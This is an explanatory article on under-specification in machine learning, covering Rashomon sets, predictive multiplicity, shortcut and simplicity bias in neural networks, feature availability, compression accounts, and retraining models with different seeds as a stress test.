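# Under-specification of learned models and their reliance on features humans do not use

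## Why a good fit does not settle what a model has learned

In machine learning, a training procedure is under-specified when it could return many different models that score almost equally well on the standard test. A good score therefore does not show which of these models the developer has. The models can base their answers on different evidence, including patterns that people cannot see, cannot interpret or would dismiss as irrelevant. They may perform almost identically on data that resemble the training data, but their performance can differ greatly when the data change, for instance when a classifier is given scans from a new hospital or a photograph of a cow on a beach.

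A training objective may give the same score to a model that uses sensible evidence and a model that uses strange evidence, or it may give the second model a higher score. These two cases are easily confused, but they need different remedies, and showing that the first occurs does not show that the second does.

### Supervised learning and the held-out test

In supervised learning, a program learns from examples to map inputs to correct outputs, or labels, such as photographs to the names of the animals in them. The developer starts with a function class, the set of all functions that the chosen kind of model can compute. The straight lines y = ax + b form a small function class with two adjustable numbers, or parameters. A neural network has millions of parameters or more, and its function class is much larger. The developer also picks a loss, a number that measures how far a function's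 outputs are from the correct labels, and then runs an algorithm that adjusts the parameters until the average loss on the training data is low. The resulting function is the model.

Before training, the developer sets aside part of the data, usually at random, and afterwards measures the model's error on this held-out part. A low error shows that the model has done more than memorise its examples, but only for data from the same source. Accuracy on the held-out part is therefore usually called in-distribution accuracy, where "distribution" means how often each kind of input and label occurs in the source. A difference between the model's training data and the data it is later used on is called a distribution shift.

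*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2022) calls the full procedure for training and validating a model a pipeline. Pipelines contain choices that nobody regards as substantive, such as the random seed. Training normally starts from random parameter values and takes the examples in random order, and the seed is a number that determines both. Some pipelines start from an already trained model and continue training it on a smaller dataset, which is called fine-tuning.

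### Many functions, one score

The equation x + y = 10 has many solutions, including (5, 5), (1, 9) and (−90, 100). Solving it more carefully or measuring the sum more precisely cannot single one out, because the equation does not contain the missing information. Adding a different equation, x − y = 2, leaves only (6, 4). D'Amour and colleagues use systems of linear equations with too few equations as their analogy for under-specification. The analogy also applies to testing, where using a larger held-out set from the same source is like measuring the same sum with less noise.

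The general definition needs a tolerance, since two models rarely have exactly equal error. Let F be the set of functions that a training procedure could return, L(f) the held-out error of a function f, and L* the lowest error that any function in F reaches. For a small number ε, the near-optimal set is

{ f in F : L(f) ≤ L* + ε }.

Much of the literature calls this the Rashomon set. The procedure is under-specified when the set contains functions that differ in ways that matter to the user. Nobody can list the whole set for a neural network, so *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) uses an empirical version, built by training a pool of models and keeping every model within ε of the best one. An empirical set can prove that variety exists but not that it is absent, because training may never have reached the other functions.

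*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) gives an example small enough to check by hand. There are 100 cases, each with two yes-or-no attributes, and 25 cases for each combination. The label is positive when exactly one attribute is "yes". A linear classifier cannot represent that rule and can get at most three of the four groups right. Four different classifiers reach this limit, each failing on a different group. All four are 75% accurate, yet any two of them disagree on 50 of the 100 cases, and all four never agree on any case.

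Two classifiers can disagree on half the cases only if their error is high. When they give different answers to a yes-or-no question, one of them is wrong, so they cannot disagree more often than their error rates added together. Marx and colleagues prove that, on the training data, a model's disagreement with the best model is at most twice the best model's error plus the tolerance. The same reasoning applies to held-out data, so two classifiers that are each 99% accurate can disagree on at most 2% of ordinary cases.

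Under-specification affects accurate models as well as weak ones, because the bound applies only to inputs from the source that supplied the test. Nothing comparable limits how two accurate models behave on other inputs, so most of the room for disagreement between highly accurate models is on inputs the held-out test does not cover. Finding that disagreement requires a stress test, an evaluation built to reveal behaviour that in-distribution accuracy does not measure. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) formalises the smallest such test that can decide between two given candidate models.

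### An epidemic with two possible peaks

D'Amour and colleagues illustrate the problem with a model from epidemiology that has only two parameters. The SIR model divides a population into a susceptible share S, an infected share I and a removed share (people who have recovered or died). The parameter β is the number of people whom an infected person would infect per day if everybody else were susceptible, and D is the average number of days for which a person stays infectious. The shares change as follows:

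dS/dt = −βSI

dI/dt = βSI − I/D

At the start nearly everybody is susceptible, so S is close to 1 and the second equation becomes dI/dt ≈ (β − 1/D) I. Infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. An analyst who fits the model to the first weeks of case counts can therefore learn that difference and not much else. Suppose that the counts grow at 0.1 a day, which means that they double about every seven days. Here are two of the infinitely many pairs that fit:

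| | β | D (days) | Growth rate, β − 1/D | R = β × D | Peak share infected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow spread, long illness | 0.2 | 10 | 0.1 | 2.0 | about 15% |
| Fast spread, short illness | 0.6 | 2 | 0.1 | 1.2 | about 1.5% |

The last column takes a short derivation. Divide the second equation by the first and write R for β × D, the number of people whom one early case infects in total. This gives dI/dS = −1 + 1/(RS). Integrating from the start of the epidemic, where S is about 1 and I about 0, gives

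I = 1 − S + (ln S)/R.

Infections stop rising when dI/dt = 0, which happens at S = 1/R. Putting that value into the formula gives the peak:

1 − 1/R − (ln R)/R = 1 − (1 + ln R)/R.

This is 1 − 1.693/2, or 0.153, for R = 2 and 1 − 1.182/1.2, or 0.015, for R = 1.2. Faris (2021) derives the same expression in *The SIR model of an epidemic* and also gives 0.15 for R = 2. In a city of a million people, the two pairs give roughly 153,000 and 15,000 people ill at once, a difference that matters a great deal for planning hospital beds.

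Holding out a random tenth of the early case counts as a test would not reveal any of this, since both pairs predict those days almost equally well. An algorithm that nudges β and D until the fit stops improving will stop at whichever good pair it reaches first, and that depends on where it started. Information of another kind settles the question at once: a clinician who knows that patients stay infectious for about ten days has ruled out the second row. (The function class is itself an assumption here. Tverskoi, Gothard and Rempala (2026), in *Approximating Peak Prevalence in Multistage SIR Epidemics*, note that the simple account of the peak generally breaks down once the model uses more realistic infectious periods.)

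### From the Rashomon effect to under-specification

Different models can often fit the same data about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman gave this phenomenon its older name, the Rashomon effect, in *Statistical Modeling* (2001), after the Japanese film in which four witnesses agree on the facts of a crime but tell very different stories about it. His example was choosing the best five of 30 predictors. There are about 140,000 possible sets, and usually many of them give equations with errors within 1% of the lowest. Breiman wrote out three such equations, and only one variable appeared in more than one of them. He also trained a small neural network 100 times on simple three-dimensional data, changing only the random starting weights, and found 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error.

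Breiman's worry was about explanation. If several equations fit equally well but differ in which variables appear important, a researcher has no grounds for saying which variables are important. Rudin (2025) writes in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that a statistician in this position cannot determine which model generated the data. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) raises the same worry about language models, pointing out that even a perfectly faithful explanation of a trained network describes one arbitrary member of the near-optimal set, and that another training run could have produced an equally good network with quite different internals.

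Marx and colleagues shifted the concern from explanations to the people affected by predictions, and called the problem predictive multiplicity. They searched for near-optimal linear classifiers on the COMPAS data, which the news organisation ProPublica had used to examine predictions of reoffending. A model only 1% less accurate than the best one gave the opposite prediction for more than 17% of the people. For 44% of them, the prediction depended on which competing model was used. These conflicts arise even when the data stay the same, so a defendant might reasonably ask why the court uses one model rather than another.

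Research on image recognition reached a similar conclusion by studying failures. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes cases in which a network passed the test without learning the intended task. It uses the term "shortcut" for a decision rule that works on the standard test but fails under conditions that the designers care about. Its toy example uses pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A feature is any function of the input that a model can use as evidence, and here any one of three features is enough to tell stars from moons: shape, position, or the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller). A held-out test with the same arrangement cannot show which of these a model uses. Geirhos and colleagues trained a simple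 network on the pictures and then moved the objects around. Its accuracy dropped to chance, so it had been using position.

That network relied on position because of its architecture. It was fully connected, so nothing tied a shape in one corner to the same shape in another. A convolutional network applies the same pattern detectors all over the image, and Geirhos and colleagues note that this design would have prevented the shortcut. Here the architecture supplied the inductive bias, which is whatever leads a learner to one function when others fit the data equally well.

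The term under-specification comes from a paper by D'Amour and colleagues, first circulated in November 2020. They trained the same models repeatedly with different random seeds and found that models with nearly identical test scores differed much more on stress tests. In *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, D'Amour and Heller (2021) describe the problem as a gap between the requirements developers have in mind and those the pipeline enforces. In *Revisiting Rashomon*, D'Amour (2021) argues that the gap widened as models became more accurate, because the gains in accuracy came from ever larger function classes, which offer more ways to predict well. D'Amour also notes that Breiman had already run a small version of the experiment.

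### Overfitting, structural conflict and under-specification

A model that does badly on new data may have overfitted, meaning that it learned accidental patterns in its training examples. Developers know this failure well and use the standard held-out test to catch it, since an overfitted model already has high error there. Failures on new data are more interesting when the model passed that test.

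One cause of such failures is structural conflict, in which the most accurate predictor on the training distribution has to use a feature that the designers do not want. D'Amour and colleagues give the example of ink marks on photographs of skin lesions. If the marks occur mostly next to melanomas, ink is good evidence of melanoma in those photographs, and a model that ignores it is less accurate on them. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tested a neural network approved as a medical device in Europe on photographs of 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas, taken before and after researchers drew on the skin with a surgical marker. With the ink, the share of harmless moles that the network correctly cleared fell from 84.1% to 45.8%, and false alarms rose from 17 to 58. When the researchers cropped out the ink, the share correctly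 cleared rose to 97.2%.

The usual summary score, AUC, fell only from 0.969 to 0.922. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Ink raised the scores of both moles and melanomas, which left much of their ranking intact but pushed many moles over the threshold for an alarm.

*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a version of this conflict for a simple regression model whose input has a relevant part and an irrelevant but correlated part. If a developer chooses the penalty on large parameters that gives the lowest in-distribution test error, the model's output will still depend on the irrelevant part.

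Under-specification can occur even when the unwanted feature gives no predictive advantage. In a structural conflict, the unwanted feature adds information that the wanted ones lack. If ink improves the diagnosis even for a model that has extracted everything from the lesion itself, the best predictor uses ink, and the developer has to change the data or the objective, or accept a lower test score. If the lesion alone is enough to determine the diagnosis, a model that uses ink and one that doesn't can be equally accurate, and both belong to the near-optimal set. A model that meets every requirement may then be available with no loss of accuracy, but nothing in the pipeline selects it.

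D'Amour and colleagues propose training the same model several times with different seeds to distinguish structural conflict from under-specification. If the cause is structural conflict, the copies should fail in similar ways, because training for accuracy favours the same unwanted feature in all of them. Their failures should differ if the cause is under-specification, because the function each run returns then depends on chance.

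Retraining a model and comparing how the copies fail gives better evidence of under-specification than of structural conflict. When copies with equal test scores fail in different ways, the pipeline did not determine the behaviour, which is hard to explain by anything except under-specification. When they fail alike, the cause may be structural conflict, but a strong inductive bias could also lead every copy to learn the same function even though the data allowed others. The fully connected network's design would presumably do this with the stars and moons. D'Amour and colleagues therefore treat retraining as a conservative probe of the near-optimal set. The melanoma study did not run this test, since it examined a single network. The case for calling its ink marks a structural conflict is that the researchers suspect, but do not show, that marks were more common beside melanomas in the training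 photographs.

### What it means for people not to use a feature

The phrase "features humans do not use" covers three kinds of feature. People cannot perceive the first kind, which includes the fine, high-frequency patterns in photographs that Geirhos and colleagues describe as almost invisible. People can see the second kind but may not know what it means. For example, anyone can see the peaks in a mass spectrum, the chart chemists use to identify a compound, but it takes a trained chemist to infer the compound's structure from them, so whether a feature is interpretable depends partly on who is looking. People see and understand the third kind but reject it, as with ink beside a mole or grass under a cow. Geirhos and colleagues recount another example, a metal token on X-rays that a pneumonia classifier could use to identify the hospital where the image was taken.

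Evidence about one of these does not carry over to the others. Showing that a classifier relies on grass, for example, does not show whether it also relies on patterns people cannot see. An invisible feature can still be legitimate. Most doctors would welcome a faint pattern that really does indicate disease, while the ink is useless to them however clearly they see it.

Imperceptible features are also the hardest to place between under-specification and structural conflict. They became known through adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has changed slightly, often imperceptibly, so that a model gets them wrong. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) attribute these errors to non-robust features. These features predict the label on ordinary data, but a tiny change to the input can destroy or reverse their correlation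 with it. They point out that the ordinary training loss contains no term that separates non-robust features from robust ones, so only a feature's predictive value counts.

The training objective does not distinguish between two features that carry the same information. But if a pattern people cannot see carries some information that the visible features lack, a model that uses both has a lower error than a model restricted to the visible features, so the objective favours the invisible pattern just as it favours ink. Ilyas and colleagues also expect any two independently trained models to learn similar non-robust features, and they use this to explain why an adversarial example made for one model often fools another. Under the retraining test, this similarity indicates structural conflict, and D'Amour and colleagues cite the work of Ilyas and colleagues as a case of it.

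The classification is still open to doubt. People label everyday photographs very well from visible features alone, so those features may be nearly sufficient on many tasks, and models might all rely on invisible ones because they share an architecture and a training algorithm. Measuring how much accuracy models lose without the invisible features would settle the question. Adversarial training, which trains a model on the worst small perturbation of each input, discourages the use of these non-robust features. If models trained this way lose accuracy on ordinary images, the features may have carried information that nothing else supplied, although the harder training problem could also explain some of the loss. If a model can drop them and score just as well, the objective never required them, and the inductive bias must explain why training produces models that use them.

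## How training picks one function among many: theory and controlled tests

When many functions fit the training data and pass the held-out test, the learner's inductive bias determines which one training produces. A counting argument shows that some such bias is necessary. Finding out what it favors takes experiments, and researchers have mostly run these on artificial datasets, where they control which features predict the label and how well.

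### What the data leave open

A learner sees that a function whose inputs and outputs are whole numbers from 0 to 18 maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and has to predict its output for 0. Most people would guess 0. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, use this example to show how little the data support that guess. Each of the 16 unseen inputs could map to any of 19 outputs, so 19¹⁶ functions (about 288 quintillion) fit the data. Exactly one in 19 of these functions maps 0 to 0, and the same fraction maps 0 to each of the other 18 outputs.

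The same counting argument works for any finite problem. With n possible inputs, k possible outputs and m inputs already seen, kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions fit the data. At any unseen input, kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of them give each possible output. So, averaged over all possible target functions, no learner does better than guessing on inputs it has not seen. Results of this kind are called "no free lunch" results.

The usual advice is to choose from a small class of functions, which leaves less room for overfitting. The function f(x) = x fits all three observations and belongs to the class of straight lines ax + b. This class has only 361 members, because the arithmetic here keeps only the remainder after division by 19. But x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 also fits the observations, and it gives 9 for the input 0, where f(x) = x gives 0. It belongs to the class x³ − 4x² + ax + b, which also has 361 members, so size gives no reason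 to prefer either class. A learner who finds the straight lines more natural had that preference before seeing any data.

A held-out test does not supply the preference either. It can reject bad functions, but something else has to lead the learner to good ones. Suppose the learner draws functions at random from those that fit and checks each one on three more inputs. About one in 6,859 will pass, and even that function will be no better than a guess on the other 13 inputs.

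Ebtekar and colleagues use the same count to show that a learner cannot tell from earlier problems which bias will work on the next. If each earlier problem is one example and the whole function that solved it is the label, past problems leave every possible function equally open for the next one. The same applies to evolution. If a population starts with every possible function equally common, the creatures that survive three days of tests do no better than chance on the fourth.

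Ebtekar and colleagues propose a bias towards accessible predictors, meaning those that a short program could produce from the information already available. The ideal form of this bias is Solomonoff induction, which averages the predictions of all possible programs and gives shorter programs more weight. It cannot be computed exactly. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that another predictor can outperform it by a large margin only if that predictor's code already contains information about the data that the learner lacked.

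It is less clear whether neural networks have a similar bias. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Buzaglo and colleagues that, in wide networks, a disproportionate share of the possible parameter settings produce functions that much narrower networks could also compute. A random search would therefore tend to find one of these functions. Narrow networks resemble short programs but are not the same, and Ebtekar and colleagues leave open whether the result extends to all short programs and to the training algorithms people use.

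The counting argument establishes that a trained model's behaviour on unseen inputs comes partly from the learner. It gives no estimate of how often under-specification does harm, because it covers all functions, nearly all of which look like random noise, and no practical task resembles their average. Even if networks prefer short programs, that is not the same as preferring the features people use.

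### Two draws with the same error

D'Amour and colleagues work out what this freedom does in a network simple enough for exact formulas. The network computes

f(x) = θ · σ(Wx)

where x is a list of d numbers and W is a matrix with N rows of random weights. The function σ is usually the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and θ is a list of N adjustable weights. Training changes only θ. W keeps its random starting values, so drawing a new W is like changing the random seed. When N exceeds the number of training examples n, infinitely many choices of θ fit the examples perfectly. The procedure takes the one with the smallest sum of squares, which is also where gradient descent (the standard algorithm for adjusting parameters) ends up if θ starts at zero.

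As the network and the dataset grow, the in-distribution error converges to a value that does not depend on W. Any two draws of W therefore give models with the same held-out score, although the two functions overlap about as little as that score allows. D'Amour and colleagues then add the same small vector to every test input, chosen to hurt the model built from one particular draw, W₀. This shift roughly triples that model's error but barely changes the error of a model built from another draw. Simulations with 80-dimensional inputs, averaged over 50 draws, agree with the formulas.

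A small shift can do so much damage because an ordinary input's length is spread over many dimensions. An input with a typical size of 1 in each of 80 dimensions has a length of about 9. A shift of length 2 is short by comparison, but if it points in a single direction, it is twice the ordinary variation in that direction. Each fitted model has slightly wrong slopes in some directions, and W partly determines which ones. The error in any one of these directions has little effect on ordinary inputs, but the shift is chosen to follow one of the worst.

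The proof assumes that the inputs lie uniformly on a sphere, that the true answer is an exact, noiseless linear function of the input, and that N, n and d all go to infinity in fixed proportions. It also lets an adversary who knows W₀ choose the shift. Natural changes, such as a new camera or a new hospital, are not chosen to exploit one model's weaknesses, so the factor of three does not predict their effect. D'Amour and colleagues argue that similar dynamics are at work in many modern pipelines, but they argue by analogy, and the claim needs evidence from those pipelines. This theoretical model supports the claim that the objective does not distinguish between functions. It has no bearing on whether the objective favours features people do not use, because nothing in it draws training towards any particular kind of feature.

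### When every network picks the simplest feature

In other settings the draw hardly matters, because the bias is strong enough that every run learns the same feature. Researchers call one such bias simplicity bias. The term was vague until *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) introduced datasets that give it a precise meaning. A decision boundary separates inputs that get one label from inputs that get the other, and the paper measures a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces this boundary needs to reach the best accuracy possible with that feature alone.

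The simplest feature is a number that is positive for one class and negative for the other, so a single cut separates them. In a more complex feature, the classes alternate along the number line in five or seven bands, so a classifier needs four or six cuts. Each example contains one simple feature and many complex ones. Every feature predicts the label perfectly by itself, so a network could rely on any of them. Relying on all of them would be safest, because an attacker would have to alter many features at once to change the answer.

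Shah and colleagues find out which features a trained network uses by randomising them. In each test example, they replace a feature's value with one drawn from the dataset without regard to the label, so the values look normal but carry no information about the label. If accuracy falls to 50% when they randomise the simple feature, but stays at 100% when they randomise all the complex ones together, the network must be using only the simple feature.

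They found this in fully connected networks, convolutional networks and recurrent networks, which read their input as a sequence. With one simple feature and 249 complex ones, a fully connected network with 2,000 hidden units still used only the simple one. In a smaller network, randomising every complex feature barely changed even the raw scores behind the predictions. The networks were able to learn the complex features, because they did so and reached 100% accuracy when Shah and colleagues removed the simple feature and trained on the same number of examples.

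Another version of the test used pictures that each joined a handwritten digit to a small photograph. One class paired the digit zero with cars, and the other paired the digit one with trucks. Four standard image networks used only the digit, although one of them reached 95.4% accuracy when it had only the photographs to classify.

Shah and colleagues also have a proof for networks with one hidden layer, trained on a simplified dataset with one simple feature, one feature in three bands and many coordinates of pure noise. After a small number of training steps, the weights on the simple feature are large, while those on the banded feature have barely changed from their random starting values. The test error is close to zero by then, so training has almost no error left to correct. This suggests that in the experiments too, whichever feature the network learns first removes the errors that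 would have driven it to learn the others. In *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, Yang, Gan and colleagues (2024) prove that examples with spurious features become separable by the model's output early in training.

In a further experiment, the complex features offered a gain in accuracy, which they had not done before. The simple feature now predicted 95% of the labels, while each complex feature still predicted 100%. The networks used only the simple feature and scored about 95% on the test, whereas networks trained without it scored 100%. Trying different learning rates and varying three other training settings made no difference. When the simple feature was present, accuracy on the training data was between 98% and 99.9%, which suggests that the networks memorised most of the cases that feature got wrong. Memorising them would have left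 little training error for the complex features to reduce.

In that result, the complex features do better on the objective over the full distribution, but the inductive bias leads training to the shortcut anyway. This makes it a case of neither indifference nor structural conflict. A developer who saw the failure might blame the data for making the shortcut too useful, even though a better predictor was available and training did not find it.

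The experiments also help explain why an adversarial example made for one model often fools another. Shah and colleagues computed a single small change that spoils a network's predictions when added to any input, and more than 99% of it fell on the simple feature. Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all had essentially the same weakness. Ilyas and colleagues attribute such transfer to the useful information in non-robust features. In Shah and colleagues' datasets, however, the simple feature carried no information that the others lacked, so a shared bias toward it was enough to produce the transfer.

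None of this shows that training favors features people ignore. In the picture test, people can recognize the digit at least as easily as the photograph. "Simple" here means simple as a function of the input numbers. A faint fixed pattern added to every picture of one class would also be simple, because a weighted sum of pixel values detects it, whether or not anyone can see it.

### Predictivity and availability

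Simplicity is only one thing that makes a feature easy for a network to learn. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish two properties that earlier work often treated as one. A feature's predictivity is how often it indicates the correct label, and its availability is how easily a model can extract it from the input.

Each example in their artificial data is built from two hidden numbers, a core feature and a potential shortcut. The core feature points to the right label in 90% of cases, and the shortcut does so at most as often. They write both numbers into a 100-dimensional input, each along its own random direction. Multiplying either number by a larger constant makes that feature more available. At an availability ratio of 64, the shortcut is scaled 64 times as strongly as the core feature.

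The most accurate classifier may use the shortcut along with the other feature, because the two are correlated. Hermann and colleagues therefore compute the statistically optimal classifier and measure how much more the network relies on the shortcut than that classifier does. This helps separate the two claims about training, because it subtracts the reliance that the objective rewards and leaves the reliance that comes from the inductive bias.

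When both features were right 90% of the time, the networks favoured the more available one. With enough extra availability, they favoured it even when it was less predictive. At an availability ratio of 64, they favoured a shortcut that was right in 85% of cases over the core feature. A much smaller ratio was enough for an image network. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a widely used convolutional network, on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours carried the two features. When the circle covered four times as many pixels as the square, the network was biased towards the circle although the square was more predictive.

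The bias grew with the depth of the network. Networks with linear hidden units showed little of it, but a single hidden layer of ReLU units was enough to create it. Hermann and colleagues derive the same contrast for very wide two-layer networks. Availability has no effect on how much a linear network relies on each feature, whereas a ReLU network relies more on whichever feature has the larger product a × μ. Here a is the feature's availability, and μ is the distance of the class averages from the midpoint, which grows with predictivity.

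A feature that is right 90% of the time has μ = 1.28 standard deviations, and one that is right 85% of the time has μ = 1.04. The formula therefore predicts that a network will rely more on the less accurate feature once that feature is more than 1.28/1.04, or about 1.24, times as available as the other. Because the derivation replaces the exact ReLU formula with a quadratic approximation and assumes that each class forms a tight cluster, it is a better guide to the direction of the bias in real networks than to its size.

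Hermann and colleagues also tested photographs of land birds and water birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The bird predicted the label in 99% of the training pictures. As they made the background more predictive, ResNet-18's accuracy on mismatched pictures, such as a water bird on land, fell far more than the optimal classifier's. The result was similar for photographs of celebrities, where the network overused smiling.

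They infer from the overuse that the background is more available than the bird. That inference alone would be circular, since availability is supposed to explain the overuse. Changing the pictures gives better evidence. Enlarging the bird, cutting patches out of the background and removing the background's colour all improved accuracy on the mismatched pictures. Area may also contribute to the well-known tendency of image classifiers to rely on texture more than shape, since texture tends to fill more of a picture.

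### Learning as compression

In these experiments the features compete while the amount of data stays roughly fixed. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, ask how the winner changes as the dataset grows. They use the minimum description length principle, which treats learning as a problem of sending a message. The receiver already has the inputs and needs the labels. The sender first transmits a rule p for predicting labels, and then whatever further information the receiver needs to recover the labels exactly. The total cost in bits is

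L(p) + Σ −log₂ p(y | x)

where L(p) is the length of the rule's description, and each term of the sum is the cost of one label y, given the probability that the rule assigned to it. The best rule is the one with the lowest total. The sender pays for the rule once and for the labels case by case, so a longer rule that predicts better pays for itself if there are enough cases.

In an example with invented numbers, a 10-bit rule is wrong on 10% of cases. If it gives each of its answers a probability of 90%, encoding a case takes 0.15 bits when the rule is right and 3.32 when it is wrong, for an average of 0.469 bits. A 1,000-bit rule that is wrong on 1% of cases averages 0.081 bits a case. It is 990 bits longer but saves 0.388 bits a case, so the total for the rule and the encoded cases is smaller after about 2,550 cases. A 20,000-bit rule that is wrong on 0.1% of cases averages 0.011 bits a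 case, and its total falls below the 1,000-bit rule's after about 274,000 cases.

| Number of cases | 10-bit rule, 10% wrong | 1,000-bit rule, 1% wrong | 20,000-bit rule, 0.1% wrong | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 479 bits | 1,081 bits | 20,011 bits | 10-bit rule |
| 10,000 | 4,700 bits | 1,808 bits | 20,114 bits | 1,000-bit rule |
| 1,000,000 | 469,000 bits | 81,800 bits | 31,400 bits | 20,000-bit rule |

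Suppose that the 10-bit rule classifies bird photographs by their background and the 1,000-bit rule classifies them by the bird. The 20,000-bit rule uses the bird and also the habits of individual photographers, who each happen to specialise in certain species. A learner that minimises the total description length relies on the background as a shortcut when it has few photographs, and on the bird when it has a moderate number. With a very large collection, it also uses the photographers' habits, which will cause errors when someone new takes the pictures.

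More data can therefore stop a model from relying on one unreliable cue and later lead it to rely on another. With little data, the learner's preference for simplicity keeps it from the more accurate rule. With a lot of data, the learner gets closer to the most accurate predictor on the training distribution, which uses the photographers' habits. Marty and colleagues point out that limiting the training data could, in this second situation, protect a model from complex cues that do not last.

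To test this, Marty and colleagues trained networks to decide whether a handwritten digit was below or above five. Each image contained three cues: the digit's shape, a colour that often matched the label, and a small watermark from a bank of random patterns. The colour was easy to learn but unreliable. The watermarks were highly predictive, but a network had to memorise the whole bank to use them. When the colour was available, the networks relied on it when data were scarce and shifted to the digit's shape as the dataset grew. When the watermarks were available, reliance on shape peaked at intermediate dataset sizes and then fell as the networks learned the patterns. A larger bank delayed this shift from shape to watermarks.

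The theory also predicted the dataset sizes at which the networks would change cues. Across all configurations, the predicted and observed sizes had a correlation of 0.976. However, the networks moved gradually from one cue to the next, while the theory predicted abrupt changes.

The high correlation is weaker evidence for compression than it looks. The ordinary training loss has no term for the length of a rule, so in the theory networks only behave as if it had one. A rule's length also can't be read directly from a network. Marty and colleagues estimate it by training networks on growing amounts of data in which only one cue carries information, and adding up the extra loss until the network has learned that cue. By this measure, a short rule is one that a network learns from few examples. The experiment most firmly establishes that how quickly networks learn each cue alone predicts which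 cue they use when several compete. The candidate rules also use entirely separate cues, while real features overlap and combine, as Marty and colleagues acknowledge.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, compute a closely related measure from the training run alone. They find that it tracks the generalisation gap on two standard datasets of small photographs, with correlations above 0.9. They note that researchers still dispute whether a preference for short descriptions explains anything about networks with more parameters than examples. Their result concerns new data from the same source as the training data, so it does not indicate which features a network will rely on after a distribution shift.

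### Architecture and training time

The compression account describes one idealised learner, but architectures differ in which features they learn easily, and training has to stop at some point. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) compares a multilayer perceptron, a plain fully connected network, with a transformer, the architecture behind most language models. The features are parities. The input is a string of d bits, and the label depends on whether a hidden half of the positions contains an odd or even number of ones. Parities are hard to learn because looking at only some of the hidden positions gives no information about the label. Longer strings make the feature less available, and flipping some of the labels makes it less predictive.

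Parities also show how strongly inductive bias affects which function a network learns. Networks of both architectures learned the correct parity from 8,000 examples of 16-bit strings and then labelled new strings perfectly. There are 65,536 such strings, so at least 57,536 were missing from the training data. Each missing string could take either label without contradicting the examples, so at least 2 to the power of 57,536 functions fit the training data.

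On harder versions of the task, the transformer performed better with wrong labels, which the perceptron tended to memorise. The perceptron was better at long strings and improved steadily with more data. With 80,000 examples, it could learn parities of 22 bits.

More data sometimes made the transformer worse. With training fixed at 10,000 steps, it did best on 8,000 examples, and when every step used fresh examples, it could not learn parities longer than 10 bits. The transformer was learning slowly rather than overfitting, since with 80,000 examples of an 18-bit parity it got only 50.6% right even on its training data. When Paren increased the number of steps in proportion to the data, the transformer learned the same parity perfectly.

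In an experiment resembling the contests between shortcuts and better features, Paren gave the networks five short parities that each agreed with the label 60% of the time and one longer parity that always agreed. With 8,000 examples, the perceptron and the transformer both fitted the training data almost perfectly, but in most settings neither used the reliable parity once it reached 10 bits. With unlimited fresh examples, the perceptron improved, but the transformer often did worse than it had with 8,000, even after 100,000 training steps.

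Marty and colleagues predict that more data will move a learner from the weak cues to the complex one. The perceptron behaved that way, but for the transformer the prediction holds only with enough training to make use of the data. In Paren, however, the transformer had about 35 times as many parameters as the perceptron at the same width setting, as well as a different learning rate and extra safeguards against overfitting. The results therefore do not isolate the effect of architecture.

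### Planted features and runs that agree

The researchers put the competing features into these datasets themselves, so they knew every candidate and could randomise each one to see whether accuracy fell. Nobody has such a list for a real photograph or medical scan, and randomisation cannot reveal reliance on a feature that nobody has thought of. Shah and colleagues connect their datasets to real failures through the hypothesis that spurious features are usually simple, which their artificial data cannot test. Hermann and colleagues come closer to real conditions with their bird photographs, but they too decided in advance which feature to test, in this case the background.

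The artificial datasets supply a clear case in which retrained copies would fail alike without any structural conflict. Shah and colleagues made every feature perfectly predictive, so the near-optimal set was large and included networks that used any one of up to 250 features or any mixture of them. Retraining with new seeds would not have revealed this, because each copy would have used the simple feature. Networks retrained without that feature lost no accuracy, which shows that the objective had never required it.

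## Retraining the same model many times

Shah and colleagues randomised every candidate feature, but researchers cannot do this with real photographs or medical records. Instead, they sample the set of near-optimal models by training the same model repeatedly and changing only something that should not matter. They then look for differences that the ordinary test does not detect. D'Amour and colleagues ran this experiment on a range of models from around 2020, and later work on much larger models uses their results as a baseline.

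### The retraining protocol

The experimenter retrains the model several times, changing only one arbitrary choice in the pipeline, usually the random seed. The copies must have about the same accuracy on held-out data, because a less accurate copy is no evidence of under-specification. The experimenter then runs stress tests on the copies. Some tests measure accuracy separately for each subgroup, such as patients with different skin types. Others alter the inputs, for example by blurring every photograph, or compare a model's outputs for two inputs that differ in one detail, such as "a man is walking" and "a woman is walking".

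Any two copies will differ a little on any test, so D'Amour and colleagues examine the variation on a stress test before they blame under-specification. They compare its size with the variation on the ordinary test or with the gap between different architectures. They also check whether ordinary accuracy predicts stress-test performance, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two tests rank the copies in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. If the copies that do best on the stress test are also slightly better on the ordinary test, the tolerance for "equally accurate" was too loose, and a developer could find the good copies by measuring ordinary accuracy more carefully.

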